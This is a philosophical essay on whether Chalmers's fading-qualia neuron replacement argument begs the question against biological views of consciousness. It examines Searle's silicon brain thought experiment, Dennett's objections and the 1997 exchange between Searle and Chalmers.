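# Do neuron replacement arguments beg the question against biological views of consciousness?

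## The replacement argument, the views it opposes, and what begging the question means

Neuron replacement arguments are thought experiments in which a surgeon replaces someone's neurons, one at a time, with artificial parts that do the same jobs, until no living neuron remains. The question is what happens to the person's conscious experience along the way. Zenon Pylyshyn, Steven Savitt, Tom Cuda and John Searle all discussed such cases between 1980 and 1992, but disagreed about what follows from them. The most developed version is David Chalmers's "fading qualia" argument. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) concluded that the silicon system at the end of the series would be conscious, as the original person was. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, considered it perhaps the strongest case for thinking that a conscious system need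 not be made of any particular material.

Critics, most notably Searle, reply that Chalmers assumes what they deny, namely that experience must continue to match judgment and behavior when the material changes. Whether the complaint is fair depends on the details of the argument and on what "begging the question" means, since philosophers use the phrase for several different faults.

### Experience and functional organization

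Philosophers in this debate use "experience" to mean what it is like to see a red shirt or have a headache. They call the properties of experience "qualia". Most parties accept that experience depends on the physical world in some lawful way, but they disagree about which physical properties it depends on. Some have proposed biochemical properties, and others quantum-mechanical ones. Chalmers proposes functional organization, which is the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, inputs and outputs.

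To specify a functional organization, one lists its components, the possible states of each, and the rules that govern them. The rules determine how each component's next state depends on the inputs and the earlier states of all the components, and how the outputs depend on those earlier states. The specification doesn't include what the components are made of, so a group of neurons and a group of chips can have the same organization if the causal relations among the chips match those among the neurons.

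An object's organization depends on how finely one divides it. Someone could accurately describe a brain as two hemispheres that influence each other, but that description is too coarse to be of much use. Chalmers works at a grain fine enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave, and he thinks the level of single neurons will probably do. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share their organization at that grain and are in corresponding states at the time in question. Without the second condition, a sleeping person could count as an isomorph of a waking twin, even though the two do not have the same experiences.

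Chalmers defends the principle of organizational invariance, which holds that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences of exactly the same kind. He offers it as a claim about the actual laws of nature, and he distinguishes logical from empirical possibility. A situation is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and empirically possible (other writers say "nomologically possible") if the actual laws of nature allow it. Chalmers grants that an isomorph with no experience may be logically possible. He points out that a world without relativity is logically possible too, and nobody thinks that this falsifies Einstein's theory. A critic therefore cannot refute organizational invariance just by coherently describing an unconscious duplicate.

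The restriction also means that Chalmers's premises must be true of experience under the actual laws, and he cannot make them true by definition. Someone might try to prove a stronger principle, on which the duplicate's experience follows as a matter of logic, by first assuming that talk of experience just is talk of functional organization. Chalmers remarks that using his thought experiments this way would be circular.

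### What biological views hold

On a biological view, consciousness depends on the brain's biological makeup or causal powers and not on functional organization alone. Two systems with the same functional organization could then differ, under the laws of nature, in whether they are conscious. Functional organization may still matter on such a view. Mogensen describes a theory on which consciousness essentially is a certain functional organization *of neural tissue*, much as water is the liquid phase of H2O and not of just any drinkable, transparent substance with polar molecules. Another liquid might do everything that water does in rivers and kettles without being water. Likewise, on this theory, a silicon duplicate might do everything that a brain does to control a body without being conscious.

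Searle's version, biological naturalism, is less strict about what a conscious system must be made of. He holds that brain processes cause consciousness in the way that stomach processes cause digestion, but he does not say that only brains could cause it. On his view, a machine could be conscious if it had causal powers equivalent to the brain's, and whether silicon could have them is an empirical question. He denies that copying the brain's functional organization would by itself copy those powers.

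Before the 1990s, defenders of such views argued mostly from strange cases. Ned Block imagined the population of China organized to reproduce the functional organization of a brain, and found it bizarre to suppose that a group mind would result. Searle made a similar point with water pipes and wind machines. Chalmers answers that it seems just as strange that 10^11 neurons should give rise to experience, and yet they do. He calls the result a stand-off, with intuitions on both sides and little to choose between them, and offers the replacement argument to break it. The argument should therefore at least draw on something other than those intuitions.

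### From Dave to Robot

Chalmers argues by *reductio*, assuming that his opponents are right and looking for an unacceptable result. He supposes that the laws of nature allow a functional isomorph of a conscious person to lack experience entirely, and that being made of silicon causes the lack. We can call the person Dave, as Mogensen does (Chalmers's 1995 paper uses "me"), and the silicon isomorph Robot.

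Dave is at a basketball game. The fans are shouting, he can smell junk food, his head is throbbing, and the players' uniforms look bright red and bright yellow to him. Robot takes in the same inputs and behaves in the same way, but by hypothesis it has no conscious experience.

Chalmers then describes a series of cases between them. In the first, a silicon chip replaces a single neuron in Dave's head. Transducers convert incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital form for the chip to process, and effectors convert the result back into the electrical and chemical outputs that the neuron would have produced. In the next case, chips replace two neighboring neurons, and a digital link can connect the chips without transducers between them. Further replacements enlarge the silicon regions, which use biochemistry only at their edges, until no biochemistry is left. If glial cells (the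 brain's other main kind of cell) turn out to matter to the processing, chips replace them too. At every stage the system stays connected to a body and remains a functional isomorph of Dave.

Experience is vivid at one end of the series and absent at the other, so it either vanishes at a single replacement or fades.

Chalmers gives several reasons to doubt that experience would disappear suddenly. A whole field of experience would depend on one neuron, or on a few molecules if the steps were finer. The point of disappearance, whether at 50 percent neural or at 25, would be arbitrary. And the laws of nature would contain a brute discontinuity unlike any other known. Chalmers anticipates the reply that small causes often have large effects, as in nonlinear dynamics. He says that the dependence in those systems is still continuous, so there are intermediate cases with intermediate values, and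 the comparison leads back to fading. His 1995 paper adds that a surgeon could swap the crucial neuron in and out and make experience blink on and off. Mogensen rightly finds this unconvincing. Some researchers take seriously the hypothesis that ordinary experience comes in discrete frames with gaps between them, and nobody would notice the gaps because nobody is conscious during them.

The remaining possibility is that experience fades. Joe is a system about halfway along, whose experience has become much poorer but has not gone. Where Dave sees bright red, Joe perhaps has an experience of tepid pink, and many shades that differ for Dave look alike to him. Where Dave hears a roar, Joe hears a distant rumble, and instead of a throbbing headache he has a mild twinge. Because Joe is Dave's functional isomorph, he still exclaims over the bright uniforms, claims to see many subtly different reds,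 and may complain about the noise. If having a judgment is a matter of functional organization, he also *judges* that his experience is as he describes it, so he is wrong about nearly all of it and has no way of finding out.

Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. Experience does fade in ordinary life, as when people fall asleep, but their functioning changes too, and drowsy people do not believe that they are wide awake and having intense experiences. Some people are badly wrong about their own experience, such as blind patients who insist that they can see, but their capacity to form beliefs is damaged, while Joe's works as well as Dave's. Chalmers finds it plausible that no rational subject with unimpaired cognition could be so massively mistaken about what it is experiencing.

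### Six claims that cannot all be true

It helps to pull the assumptions apart, since different critics object to different ones.

1. Dave is vividly conscious and Robot is not conscious.
2. The series of cases between them is possible under the laws of nature.
3. Experience does not vanish at a single step, so some half-replaced system, Joe, is conscious but has much poorer experience than Dave.
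4. Joe's functional organization fixes what he judges about his experience, so he judges as Dave does.
5. Joe is rational and unimpaired.
6. A conscious, rational, unimpaired subject is not systematically wrong about its own experience.

The six claims contradict each other. Claims (1) and (2) imply that there could be a series of systems that begins with vivid experience and ends with none. Claim (3) implies that Joe, in the middle of the series, is conscious but has faint colors and muffled sounds. Claim (4) implies that he judges the colors to be bright and the sounds loud, as Dave does. These judgments are correct for Dave, but Joe's experience is much poorer, so he is systematically wrong about it. Claims (5) and (6) together imply that he is not. At least one of the six claims must therefore be false, and Chalmers rejects (1), concluding that Robot is conscious. Since the reasoning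 doesn't depend on silicon, he extends the conclusion to isomorphs made of any material, including a network of tiny people who each do the work of one neuron, and even a single clerk who keeps the whole system running as marks on paper.

In a companion argument, "dancing qualia", Chalmers imagines a switch that swaps part of a person's brain for a silicon duplicate and back, so that their experience would flip between red and blue without their noticing. He first thought this the more powerful of the two arguments, but Mogensen reports that Chalmers now prefers fading qualia.

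Someone can keep (1) by rejecting any of the other five claims. They could reject (2) on the ground that no chip could do a neuron's job. Chalmers replies that a merely technological obstacle is irrelevant, and that if silicon really cannot reproduce the organization, then silicon systems are not isomorphs and organizational invariance does not apply to them. Mogensen also notes that the principle is a conditional, which could be true even if every possible isomorph of a human brain were made of neurons and glia. Rejecting (2) therefore lets someone maintain that no silicon machine will be conscious in the way Dave is, but it does not show that organization is insufficient.

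Claim (3) fails if experience vanishes at a step, or if at some stages there is no fact of the matter about whether the half-replaced person is conscious. Mogensen's own response is roughly the second. Searle's story about a silicon brain, in which experience shrinks while outward behavior continues, conflicts with (4), because the patient knows that something has gone wrong. Mogensen reports that Block has doubts about (5). Block thinks that Joe's introspection is failing badly, and that calling him healthy merely because he is functionally just like Dave begs the question.

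Premise (6), the accuracy premise, is the one that defenders of a biological view have the most obvious reason to question, and also the one for which Chalmers can cite the most everyday support. It is closely related to what he calls structural coherence, the principle that the structure of experience mirrors the structure of what is available for controlling behavior and report.

### Three faults with one name

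The crudest way to beg the question is to use the conclusion as a premise. McKeon (2015), in *Inference, Circularity, and Begging the Question*, gives the example "Sam Clemens lived in Hartford, Connecticut; therefore Mark Twain lived in Hartford, Connecticut." Clemens was Twain, so the two sentences state the same proposition in different words. Chalmers does not do this. None of claims (2) to (6) amounts to saying that Robot is conscious, and someone could believe any one of them while denying that Robot is conscious.

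A premise can also differ from the conclusion but depend on it for support. Gorham (1996), in *Does Scientific Realism Beg the Question?*, repeats the stock example: God exists because the Bible says so, and the Bible is the word of God. According to Ritola (2009), in *Two Accounts of Begging the Question*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *Begging the question* (1999) holds that an argument begs the question if the belief of the person using it in a premise depends on their belief in the conclusion, or on their reason for believing the conclusion.

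On this account, the same argument can beg the question when one person gives it but not when another does. Ritola's example is "Jones is a man who has never married; therefore Jones is a bachelor." Someone who learned the premise from the municipal registers has given a good argument. The argument is circular if the person decided from Jones's appearance that he was a bachelor, inferred that he had never married, forgot having done so, and now offers the second belief as proof of the first. Ritola adds that some premises could not be justified for anyone except by way of the conclusion, and he would keep this more objective test alongside Sinnott-Armstrong's. On either test, deciding whether Chalmers begs the question requires looking at what supports the accuracy premise, not just at what it states.

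The third fault is using a premise that the argument's intended audience has no reason to accept. Gorham's example is "Animals are automata, so we have no moral obligations to animals." The premise does not restate the conclusion, and one could perhaps establish it separately, but it will not persuade anyone who started out thinking that we have moral obligations to animals. David Sanford, in *Begging the Question* (1972), thought that people usually understand the charge this way, as depending on the beliefs of the person, or sort of person, the argument is aimed at.

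Frank Jackson worked out why such an argument fails, in "Petitio and the Purpose of Arguing" (1984) and again in a chapter of his book *Conditionals* (1987). Davies (2008), in *Two Purposes of Arguing and Two Epistemic Projects*, sets out the later version. People argue, Jackson observes, for two purposes. Sometimes they want to tease out what a listener's beliefs already commit the listener to, and then they need not supply any new evidence. At other times they want to convince someone who doubts the conclusion. In that case, by choosing certain premises, the speaker implicitly offers the listener the evidence behind them, in Jackson's phrase, "for borrowing". But evidence supports a claim only against a background of other beliefs. Write *P* for the premise, *E* for the evidence, and *B*ₛ and *B*ₕ for the background beliefs of speaker and hearer. It can happen that

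Pr(*P* | *E* & *B*ₛ) > Pr(*P* | *B*ₛ), while Pr(*P* | *E* & *B*ₕ) ≤ Pr(*P* | *B*ₕ).

The evidence makes the premise more likely for the speaker but not for the hearer. Jackson says that if any sane person who doubted the conclusion would be in the hearer's position, the argument is useless for convincing doubters and properly counts as begging the question. Davies illustrates this with G. E. Moore's proof of an external world, which argues that Moore has hands and that if he has hands, there is an external world. Moore's evidence is how his hands look and feel. A skeptic who believes that a scientist is feeding deceptive experiences to a handless brain would expect the same look and feel, so the evidence gives the skeptic no reason to think the hands are real.

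Chalmers's evidence is the many ordinary cases in which rational, attentive people are roughly right about their own experience. All of those people have brains made of neurons. The serious form of the question-begging charge is that, given a biological view, these cases provide little or no evidence about Joe.

This third notion is easily confused with a much weaker complaint, that the arguer has used a premise the opponent does not accept. Gorham objects that if this were a fallacy, most philosophical arguments would be fallacious. He imagines telling an American gun-rights advocate that the Second Amendment does not protect personal gun ownership, and that federal laws against it are therefore constitutional. The advocate will dispute the premise, but the speaker commits no fallacy if he is ready to defend it by citing Supreme Court rulings. Gorham also repeats a warning from the nineteenth-century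 logician Augustus De Morgan that people tend to cry "begging the question" as soon as they see that a proposition, if established, would settle the matter against them.

John Martin Fischer and Garrett Pendergraft reach a similar conclusion in a paper on free will, *Does the Consequence Argument Beg the Question?* (2013). They consider the proposal that an argument begs the question when nobody would accept its premise without already being convinced of the conclusion. They reject it because it makes a point about evidence depend on the psychology of particular people. They suggest asking instead whether the arguer has any reason for the premise that is independent of the conclusion. The same correction applies to the audience. Whether the replacement argument begs the question depends on whether someone who starts from a biological view has a reason to believe the accuracy premise, not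 on whether Searle believes it.

### Validity and cost

Claims (2) to (6) together entail that Robot is conscious if Dave is, but that alone does not make the argument question-begging, since the premises of any valid argument jointly entail its conclusion. Fischer and Pendergraft take their epigraph from Peter van Inwagen, who recalls that Roderick Chisholm, facing a similar charge, said he seemed to have been accused of the fallacy of affirming the antecedent, which is actually a valid form of inference. People can hold several beliefs, each for its own good reasons, and never put them together. Someone may have thought that silicon duplicates would be unconscious, that experience does not vanish suddenly, and that sane people know roughly what they are experiencing, and may learn from Chalmers that these beliefs are hard to reconcile. This is Jackson's teasing-out, and used in this way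 the argument does not beg the question against anyone who already holds the premises.

A defender of a biological view who does *not* already hold them is harder to persuade, because logic alone doesn't determine which claim to drop. One can reason backwards, from (1) through (5) to the falsity of (6), and the resulting argument is as valid as Chalmers's. Chalmers knows this and says he has no proof, adding that proof is hardly possible in a field where one cannot even disprove the hypothesis that there is only one conscious being. He offers a "plausibility argument" instead: opponents can keep their view, but doing so commits them to more than they might have expected. He compares its role to that of Schrödinger's cat in quantum mechanics, which refutes no interpretation outright but which every interpretation has to deal with.

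Since the six claims cannot all be true, the probabilities that a person gives to their being false must add up to at least 1. Someone who is 90 percent sure of claim (1) must therefore have at least 90 percentage points of doubt about the other five combined. They could put nearly all of it on the accuracy premise, which would mean thinking it quite likely that sane and attentive subjects can be hopelessly wrong about their own experience. Or they could spread it evenly, at 18 points each, in which case no single premise looks especially doubtful and rejecting Chalmers's conclusion seems a good deal easier than he suggests. His conclusion also covers the water pipes and the clerk with the paper, and a person who finds those cases incredible has some reason to hold on to (1). For anyone reasoning this way, to say that Chalmers begs the question is to say that he has given them no reason they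 could use to keep their doubt about the accuracy premise low.

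## Searle's silicon brain: experience shrinks while behavior continues

Searle's silicon brain story, which he told in lectures for years before Chalmers published his argument, threatens claim (4). In it, a patient whose brain is half replaced knows that experience is disappearing but cannot say so. If the laws of nature allow Joe to be in that position, Chalmers cannot object that Joe would be deluded about his own experience.

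### Three outcomes of one operation

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle asks readers to imagine that their brains are deteriorating and they are slowly going blind. Doctors plug silicon chips into the visual cortex, and normal sight returns. The deterioration continues, and the doctors keep adding chips until the whole brain is silicon. Searle describes three possible outcomes for the patient (pp. 65–68).

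Perhaps the patient goes on having the same thoughts, experiences and memories, because the chips duplicate both the brain's input-output functions and the mental phenomena that normally underlie them.

Searle also imagines that your experience shrinks while your behavior stays the same. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see. You want to cry out that you are going totally blind, but you hear your voice say, without your control, "I see a red object in front of me." Eventually you have no conscious life, though observers think you are fine.

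In another version of Searle's thought experiment, your mind survives but you become completely paralyzed. You hear the doctors decide that you are brain dead and that they might as well unplug the system. Searle remarks that the chips are hardly necessary here, since cutting the motor nerves would have the same effect, and people with the nerve disease Guillain-Barré syndrome can be fully conscious while paralyzed.

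Searle concludes on page 69 that behavior is not sufficient for mental phenomena, since it continues without them in the shrinking case, and not necessary, since they continue without it in the paralysis case. He calls this "the principle of the independence of consciousness and behavior". He is arguing against philosophers who believe both that brains cause consciousness and that consciousness has some conceptual or logical connection to outward behavior. He thinks the cases show that a brain's capacity to cause consciousness is conceptually distinct from its capacity to move the body, and that anyone who sees this must give up the conceptual connection. They can still accept a causal connection, because he says conscious states normally mediate between sensory input and behavior.

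Searle says on page 66 that his thought experiment concerns only logical or conceptual possibility, and that it is "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons. He had sounded less sure two years earlier, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), where he wrote that for all anyone knew, a thinking machine made of silicon chips might be possible. Some later writers have misread the thought experiment. *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2014), for instance, reports Searle as maintaining that experience would gradually vanish, but he maintains only that one can coherently imagine it vanishing.

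Chalmers can grant all of that. A conflict arises only if someone uses the shrinking case outside Searle's chapter to answer the replacement argument, as an account of what could happen to Joe under the actual laws of nature. The case then has to meet a stricter standard than Searle designed it for.

### Same outputs, different insides

The case also has to involve a functional isomorph of the brain. Searle supposes on page 67 that the chips duplicate the input-output functions of "the whole central nervous system", and on page 68 he says they duplicated only "certain input-output functions of the brain". A device could duplicate input-output functions without being a functional isomorph, because it could be organized quite differently from a brain.

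Suppose a surgeon removes a patient's failing visual cortex, puts nothing in its place, and installs a computer between the rest of the brain and the muscles. The computer uses its own feed from the eyes to work out what the patient would have said with good eyesight, and makes the mouth say it. The rest of the brain no longer receives visual signals and reacts as any brain would, so the patient realizes that they are blind. When they try to say so, the computer discards the command, and they hear their own voice say that they see a red object.

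This closely matches Searle's description, including the amazement and the loss of control, and nothing in it seems to require strange laws of nature. But the patient's brain no longer has its original organization, so the patient's case differs from Joe's, and organizational invariance does not apply to it.

If the patient is instead an isomorph, the chips in the visual cortex send the rest of the brain exactly the signals that the missing neurons would have sent. The neurons with which the patient forms beliefs about what they see receive their usual input, and the commands those neurons send reach the mouth. Nothing overrides the patient at any point, so nothing could count as the loss of control that Searle describes. The only supposition left is that experience shrinks while everything else goes on as before. That is Chalmers's fading scenario, which lacks the trapped observer who made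 Searle's version vivid.

The same gap affects Searle's conclusion. On page 69 he says that "behavior, functional role, and causal relations are irrelevant" to whether conscious phenomena exist. His shrinking case keeps only inputs and outputs fixed, so at most it supports the part about behavior. He then imagines engineers replacing conscious, miserable factory robots with unconscious ones that have different hardware but the same input-output functions. Here too, only the inputs and outputs have to match. Someone who thinks, as Chalmers does, that consciousness goes with internal organization could accept both stories without changing their view.

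### Dennett's second consciousness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who defended the kind of materialism that Searle's book attacks, thought the shrinking case failed even on Searle's own assumptions. In his *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1993), Dennett suggested that while you are dying, another consciousness is taking over your body. It calls itself by your name, recalls your memories and uses your skills, and it is the one reporting the red object. Searle cannot dismiss this as impossible, because he has already allowed, in the outcome where nothing changes, that a silicon brain might be conscious. Dennett therefore argued that the story doesn't show that the chips failed to produce consciousness.

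If the objection is that Searle has failed to describe a possible case of behavior without consciousness, it is weaker than Dennett supposed. Searle needs only one such case, and he can stipulate that no other conscious subject takes over the body. This case isn't ruled out by a second one in which the outward behavior is the same but another subject does take over.

Dennett is right about the method, though. Searle tells readers to ask "What would it be like for me?" and to notice that they can imagine their conscious thoughts shrinking to zero. A reader who does this imagines the end of their own experience, but not that the body has no experience, because the exercise would not reveal experience that belonged to somebody else. Without further argument, a first-person thought experiment cannot show that a normally behaving silicon system could be unconscious.

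Dennett also thought that a later part of the book flatly contradicts the independence of consciousness and behavior. On pages 107 to 109, Searle suggests that consciousness evolved because it gives animals greater flexibility, sensitivity and creativity. In that case, Dennett said, patients who find their bodies still behaving flexibly and creatively should bet that a silicon consciousness is responsible. The two passages are consistent, because Searle means conceptual independence, and one thing can be conceptually independent of another while regularly causing it. But Dennett's objection is a good one about evidence. Someone who believes Searle's evolutionary account should expect the loss of consciousness to affect behavior, and should therefore doubt that the shrinking case could actually occur. That doubt doesn't undermine Searle's chapter, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to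 use his patient as a counterexample to a law of nature.

### No room for amazement

Chalmers thinks that Joe could not be like Searle's patient, with true beliefs about his fading experience that never affect his behavior. (He sets the paralysis case aside in a note, since a system that has lost functions is not an isomorph.)

Suppose Joe believes "I can't see anything" and Dave does not. Chalmers says that unless one is a very strong kind of dualist, a difference in belief must correspond to some difference in how the system works. That difference need not affect what Joe says, but it must be in some process. What in Joe could account for the new belief?

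Chalmers argues that the neurons remaining in the patient's head cannot produce the new belief, because they are a subset of Dave's neurons and are doing what they did in Dave, where they supported ordinary beliefs about a basketball game. Searle can hardly credit the chips with the patient's horror either, because he stipulates that these chips lack the brain's power to produce conscious mental states, although he denied in an exchange in The New York Review of Books having concluded that only systems made of neurons can be conscious. Chalmers calls it magical to suppose that neurons and chips produce the belief together through some interaction, because the interaction would leave no trace in the processing.

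Chalmers adds that the change would be enormous. He says it might just be plausible that new material could turn a few red experiences blue, but it is much less plausible that it could turn "Nice basketball game" into "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" A law that tied beliefs to physical states in this way would have to assign "pretty colors!" to an organization in neurons and "Alas!" to the same organization in silicon, and he sees no reason why any law should do that.

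The point about the remaining neurons is the most persuasive part of this, and it does not depend on a functionalist theory of belief. When people ordinarily go blind, the visual parts of the brain stop sending their usual signals, and other parts react to the change. In Joe, the chips keep sending the usual signals. Someone who thinks that beliefs are states of living tissue, and that silicon can never have any, still has to explain how Joe's remaining neurons could detect that he is going blind.

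Chalmers's reasoning does have a gap, because a part can mean something that the whole did not. Deleting "not" from "I do not see it" leaves the other words unchanged, but they now mean the opposite. Similarly, a subset of Dave's neurons might support a belief that Dave lacked, once the others are gone. But this doesn't help Searle's case much, because his patient has to form the *right* new beliefs, thinking they are going blind when the surgeon starts on vision and deaf when the surgeon starts on hearing. Removing neurons gives no reason to expect that the remaining ones would keep getting this right.

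Chalmers does not beg the question here. The thought experiment stipulates that the remaining neurons carry on as before, and the assumption that the chips contribute no beliefs comes from Searle. Searle is also committed to the assumption that beliefs depend on physical processes, since he rejects dualism and says in chapter 7 that neurophysiological facts are always causally sufficient for mental ones. A defender of a biological view can therefore accept each step for their own reasons, and should give up the amazed patient, at least as a description of Joe.

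But this establishes only half of claim (4). For Joe to judge as Dave does, he must have all of Dave's judgments and no others. To show that Joe keeps Dave's judgments, Chalmers assumes that judgment is a matter of functional organization. He knows that some readers will reject this assumption. In discussing dancing qualia, he tells them that swapping a neural circuit for a silicon one could hardly cause "the addition of significant new judgments", but this reply doesn't address whether existing judgments could be lost.

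### If thought fades with experience

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (pp. 156–162), Searle argues that every unconscious belief, desire or other state that is about something must in principle be accessible to consciousness. He calls this the connection principle.

The argument starts from the fact that people think about things under some aspects and not others. A man who knows no chemistry can want water without wanting H2O. Searle calls this feature of a mental state its "aspectual shape". He argues that behavior cannot settle which shape a desire has, because everything the man does to get water also gets him H2O. Asking him doesn't settle it either, since one would have to know what he means by the words. Searle says the same of facts about neurons, if they are described only as facts about neurons. Yet a man in dreamless sleep can believe that Denver is the capital of Colorado. His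 belief has an aspectual shape, although the only thing going on in his head is neurophysiology, which has none of its own. Searle's solution is that the sleeper's belief consists in his brain's capacity to cause conscious thoughts with that shape, so a brain state without such a capacity would not be a belief.

It follows that a completely unconscious being could have no beliefs or desires. Searle credits this objection to Block and accepts the consequence (pp. 163–164). One could program such a being to say that it wants water and does not want H2O, but he thinks there would be no fact about what it meant by either word. He borrows this reasoning from W. V. Quine, who argued that all the facts about a speaker's verbal behavior are compatible with conflicting translations of the speaker's words. Quine took this to be true of people, whereas Searle thinks it is true only of beings without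 consciousness.

Robot, then, believes nothing. When Robot praises the bright uniforms, it only behaves as if it had a thought about them. Joe is somewhere in between. As chips replace his neurons, states that were once beliefs lose the power to cause conscious thoughts and become mere imitations of beliefs. He does not think "I'm going blind", since nothing has caused him to have that thought. He says "What bright uniforms!" without fully thinking it, much like the speaker in a case that Pylyshyn put to Searle in 1980, who keeps talking as his words lose their meaning. Some of Searle's own wording supports this reading. A few lines after describing the patient's amazement, he speaks of "internal conscious thought processes" shrinking to zero, and a person whose thoughts were shrinking to zero could hardly be amazed by it.

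A defender of a biological view who takes this position can reject claim (4) without attributing any new beliefs to Joe. Chalmers demands a physical difference to accompany Joe's loss of thoughts, and Joe's loss of neurons provides one. The law involved is no more arbitrary than the biological view's existing law that the right material is needed to produce experience. The defender can also keep the accuracy premise, since a person who does not really judge that their experience is vivid is not mistaken about it. Chalmers says something similar about the far end of the series, where all is dark inside. He allows that a system there could perhaps be that misguided in its claims, because "in a sense there is nobody in there to be wrong". The proposal extends this reasoning to cases partway back toward Dave.

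This reply requires the connection principle, or something like it, to be true, so it is not available to someone who holds a biological view of experience but accepts that silicon could think. Dennett did not think Searle had given good reasons for excluding unconscious states with aspectual shapes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that people who reject Searle's link between consciousness and intentionality (the "aboutness" of mental states) might hold that a program can create understanding without creating consciousness. But Mogensen lists Terence Horgan and John Tienson, Brian Loar, and Angela Mendelovici alongside Searle as philosophers who think that intentionality requires consciousness.

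Those who can use it must be willing to say odd things about Joe. He follows the game, corrects a friend who has the score wrong, and can discuss at length whether half-silicon people are conscious, yet they must say that less and less of this is thinking. One may then doubt that he is still rational and unimpaired, which puts claim (5) in question along with claim (4). The first-person exercise is also little help here. Readers can imagine discovering to their horror that they are going blind, but it is much harder to imagine gradually losing the thoughts they would need to make such a discovery.

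The more serious difficulty is that, to protect the accuracy premise, the *content* of Joe's judgments about his experience has to change as the experience fades. Suppose he is only dimly conscious of thinking that he is having a bright red experience. If the experience is in fact pink, he is wrong, however dim the thought is. The connection principle does not guarantee that the content will change, because it says only that a belief must be the sort of thing that could become conscious.

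The order of the operations matters. Searle gives two different accounts of what is decaying in his patient. When he explains on page 67 how consciousness could disappear while behavior continues, he supposes that it depends on specific regions, perhaps the reticular formation (a network of neurons in the brainstem), and that these regions deteriorate. If so, all of the patient's conscious experience would presumably decline, and thought could well decline with it. But when he first tells the story, the doctors begin with the visual cortex. Mogensen considers a version of the replacement series in which the surgeon first replaces all and only the neurons that encode visual information, and observes that a defender of a biological view might be expected to say that Joe then has Dave's experience without the visual part.

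Suppose this happens. Joe hears the crowd, feels his headache, and is fully conscious of his own thoughts. The tissue he thinks with is untouched and can still cause conscious thoughts as well as Dave's can. By Searle's test, his judgment that he sees bright red uniforms is then a genuine belief with a definite aspectual shape. Losing visual experience would not by itself remove that content, since people who lose their sight as adults can still think about red. Joe still falsely believes that he sees, and he has no new belief that he is blind because nothing in him could constitute one.

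So the proposal can keep the accuracy premise true in some replacement series, such as one that begins with whatever sustains consciousness in general, but it must do so in every series, because the surgeon may replace neurons in any order and Chalmers needs only one order in which experience goes and the judgments about it remain. The order in Searle's story is one, unless replacing the visual neurons would also damage the rest of Joe's experience and thought. A defender who accepts that description of Joe has to say that a conscious person, thinking clearly, could be completely wrong about whether they are having any visual experience at all.

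## The two senses of "noticing" in Searle's 1997 charge

Chalmers finds it incredible that a clear-headed person could lose most of their experience and never notice. In 1997, Searle objected in The New York Review of Books that Chalmers was using "notice" in a special sense, and that the argument therefore begged the question. He had made a cruder objection there two months earlier.

### The unconscious robot

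In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) restated the replacement argument at greater length and also argued that consciousness is not a physical feature of the world. Searle (1997) reviewed the book that March in *Consciousness & the Philosophers* and disliked most of it. He treated fading and dancing qualia as two versions of one argument. On his reading, Chalmers holds that experience cannot fade or change while organization stays constant, because any change in mental contents must be "mirrored in a change in functional organization", which would show up in behavior. Searle said that this "just begs the question by repeating the point at issue".

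If Chalmers had argued that way, Searle would have been right. Experiences are mental contents too, so the premise would already say that experience cannot change unless organization does. But in Chalmers's 1995 paper, the words Searle quotes come from a sentence about "cognitive contents". Chalmers was arguing that the *beliefs* of Searle's trapped patient could not change so drastically while every process in the brain went on as before. Someone can accept that and still think that experience might change while beliefs stay the same. The person would then be mistaken about their experience, which is why Chalmers needs the accuracy premise that Searle's summary omits.

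Searle also asked readers to imagine a robot that behaves as if it were conscious but isn't. He supposed that brain processes cause consciousness and that the robot lacks any brain-like structure sufficient to cause it. The robot would then have the functional organization without consciousness, and Searle said nothing in Chalmers's argument shows that this is impossible.

A robot that behaves like a conscious person need not be anyone's functional isomorph, so suppose its builders also copied the internal organization. It is then the same as Chalmers's Robot, which Chalmers has already assumed, for the sake of argument, to be unconscious. From this assumption he derives a result that he thinks nobody should accept. Repeating the assumption doesn't answer him, since a critic of a *reductio* has to say which later step goes wrong or why the result is tolerable. The point about brain processes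 doesn't help either, because brains might cause consciousness through their organization. Elsewhere in the review, Searle compares an artificial brain to a diesel engine, which must match a gas engine's power to drive the car as fast, but does so with different fuel and no spark plugs. The comparison leaves open which features of a brain its replacement would have to share.

### The letter and the replies

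In a letter published in May, Chalmers (1997) replied that his detailed argument was "not recognizable in the trivial argument" that Searle had rebutted. His basic idea was that if organizational invariance is false, there can be "massive changes in conscious experience which a subject can never notice".

In his printed reply, Searle said that Chalmers uses "notice" to refer to "the noticing behavior of a nonconscious functional organization", not to conscious noticing. On his reading, Chalmers assumes that any radical change in a person's consciousness, including their conscious noticing, must come with a matching change in the nonconscious organization that produces noticing behavior. Searle wrote that this "is precisely the point at issue" and that Chalmers gave no argument for it.

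Chalmers replied on his website. He agreed that the subject would insist that nothing had changed, and called this "a trivial consequence" of holding the organization fixed. He also agreed that Searle's view allows the subject to notice the change consciously and be unable to say so. But he said that he had argued, rather than merely assumed, that this cannot happen. He pointed to his case against the trapped patient on pages 258 and 259 of his book, which he said Searle had not addressed.

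### Paralyzed but conscious

In March, in a side dispute within the same exchange, Searle pointed to patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome who are awake and terrified but so completely paralyzed that doctors think they are brain-dead. He called their functional organization "inappropriate" and concluded that consciousness and organization do not always occur together.

Chalmers replied that this gets the logic wrong. Organizational invariance means that systems with the *same* organization have the same experiences. It doesn't imply that anything organized differently from a healthy person is unconscious, so conscious patients who function differently aren't counterexamples. Searle's phrase "perfect match" probably encouraged the mistake, since it suggests that each kind of experience can go with only one organization, which Chalmers never claimed.

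In May Searle reversed the example, saying that as far as physical behavior goes, these patients function exactly like people who are totally unconscious. He concluded that, by Chalmers's definition, the two groups have the same organization but differ in consciousness. This version has the right form, because two systems with the same organization and different experiences would refute the principle, but the premise that their organization is the same is false. As Chalmers pointed out, all sorts of complex functioning goes on inside these patients' heads that does not go on in unconscious people. A patient who hears the doctors discuss switching off the ventilator understands them, draws conclusions and panics. These internal states cause one another, and Chalmers's definition of functional organization includes them. So did Searle's account in the March review, where he wrote that a functional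 organization processes its input "through a sequence of internal cause-and-effect relations".

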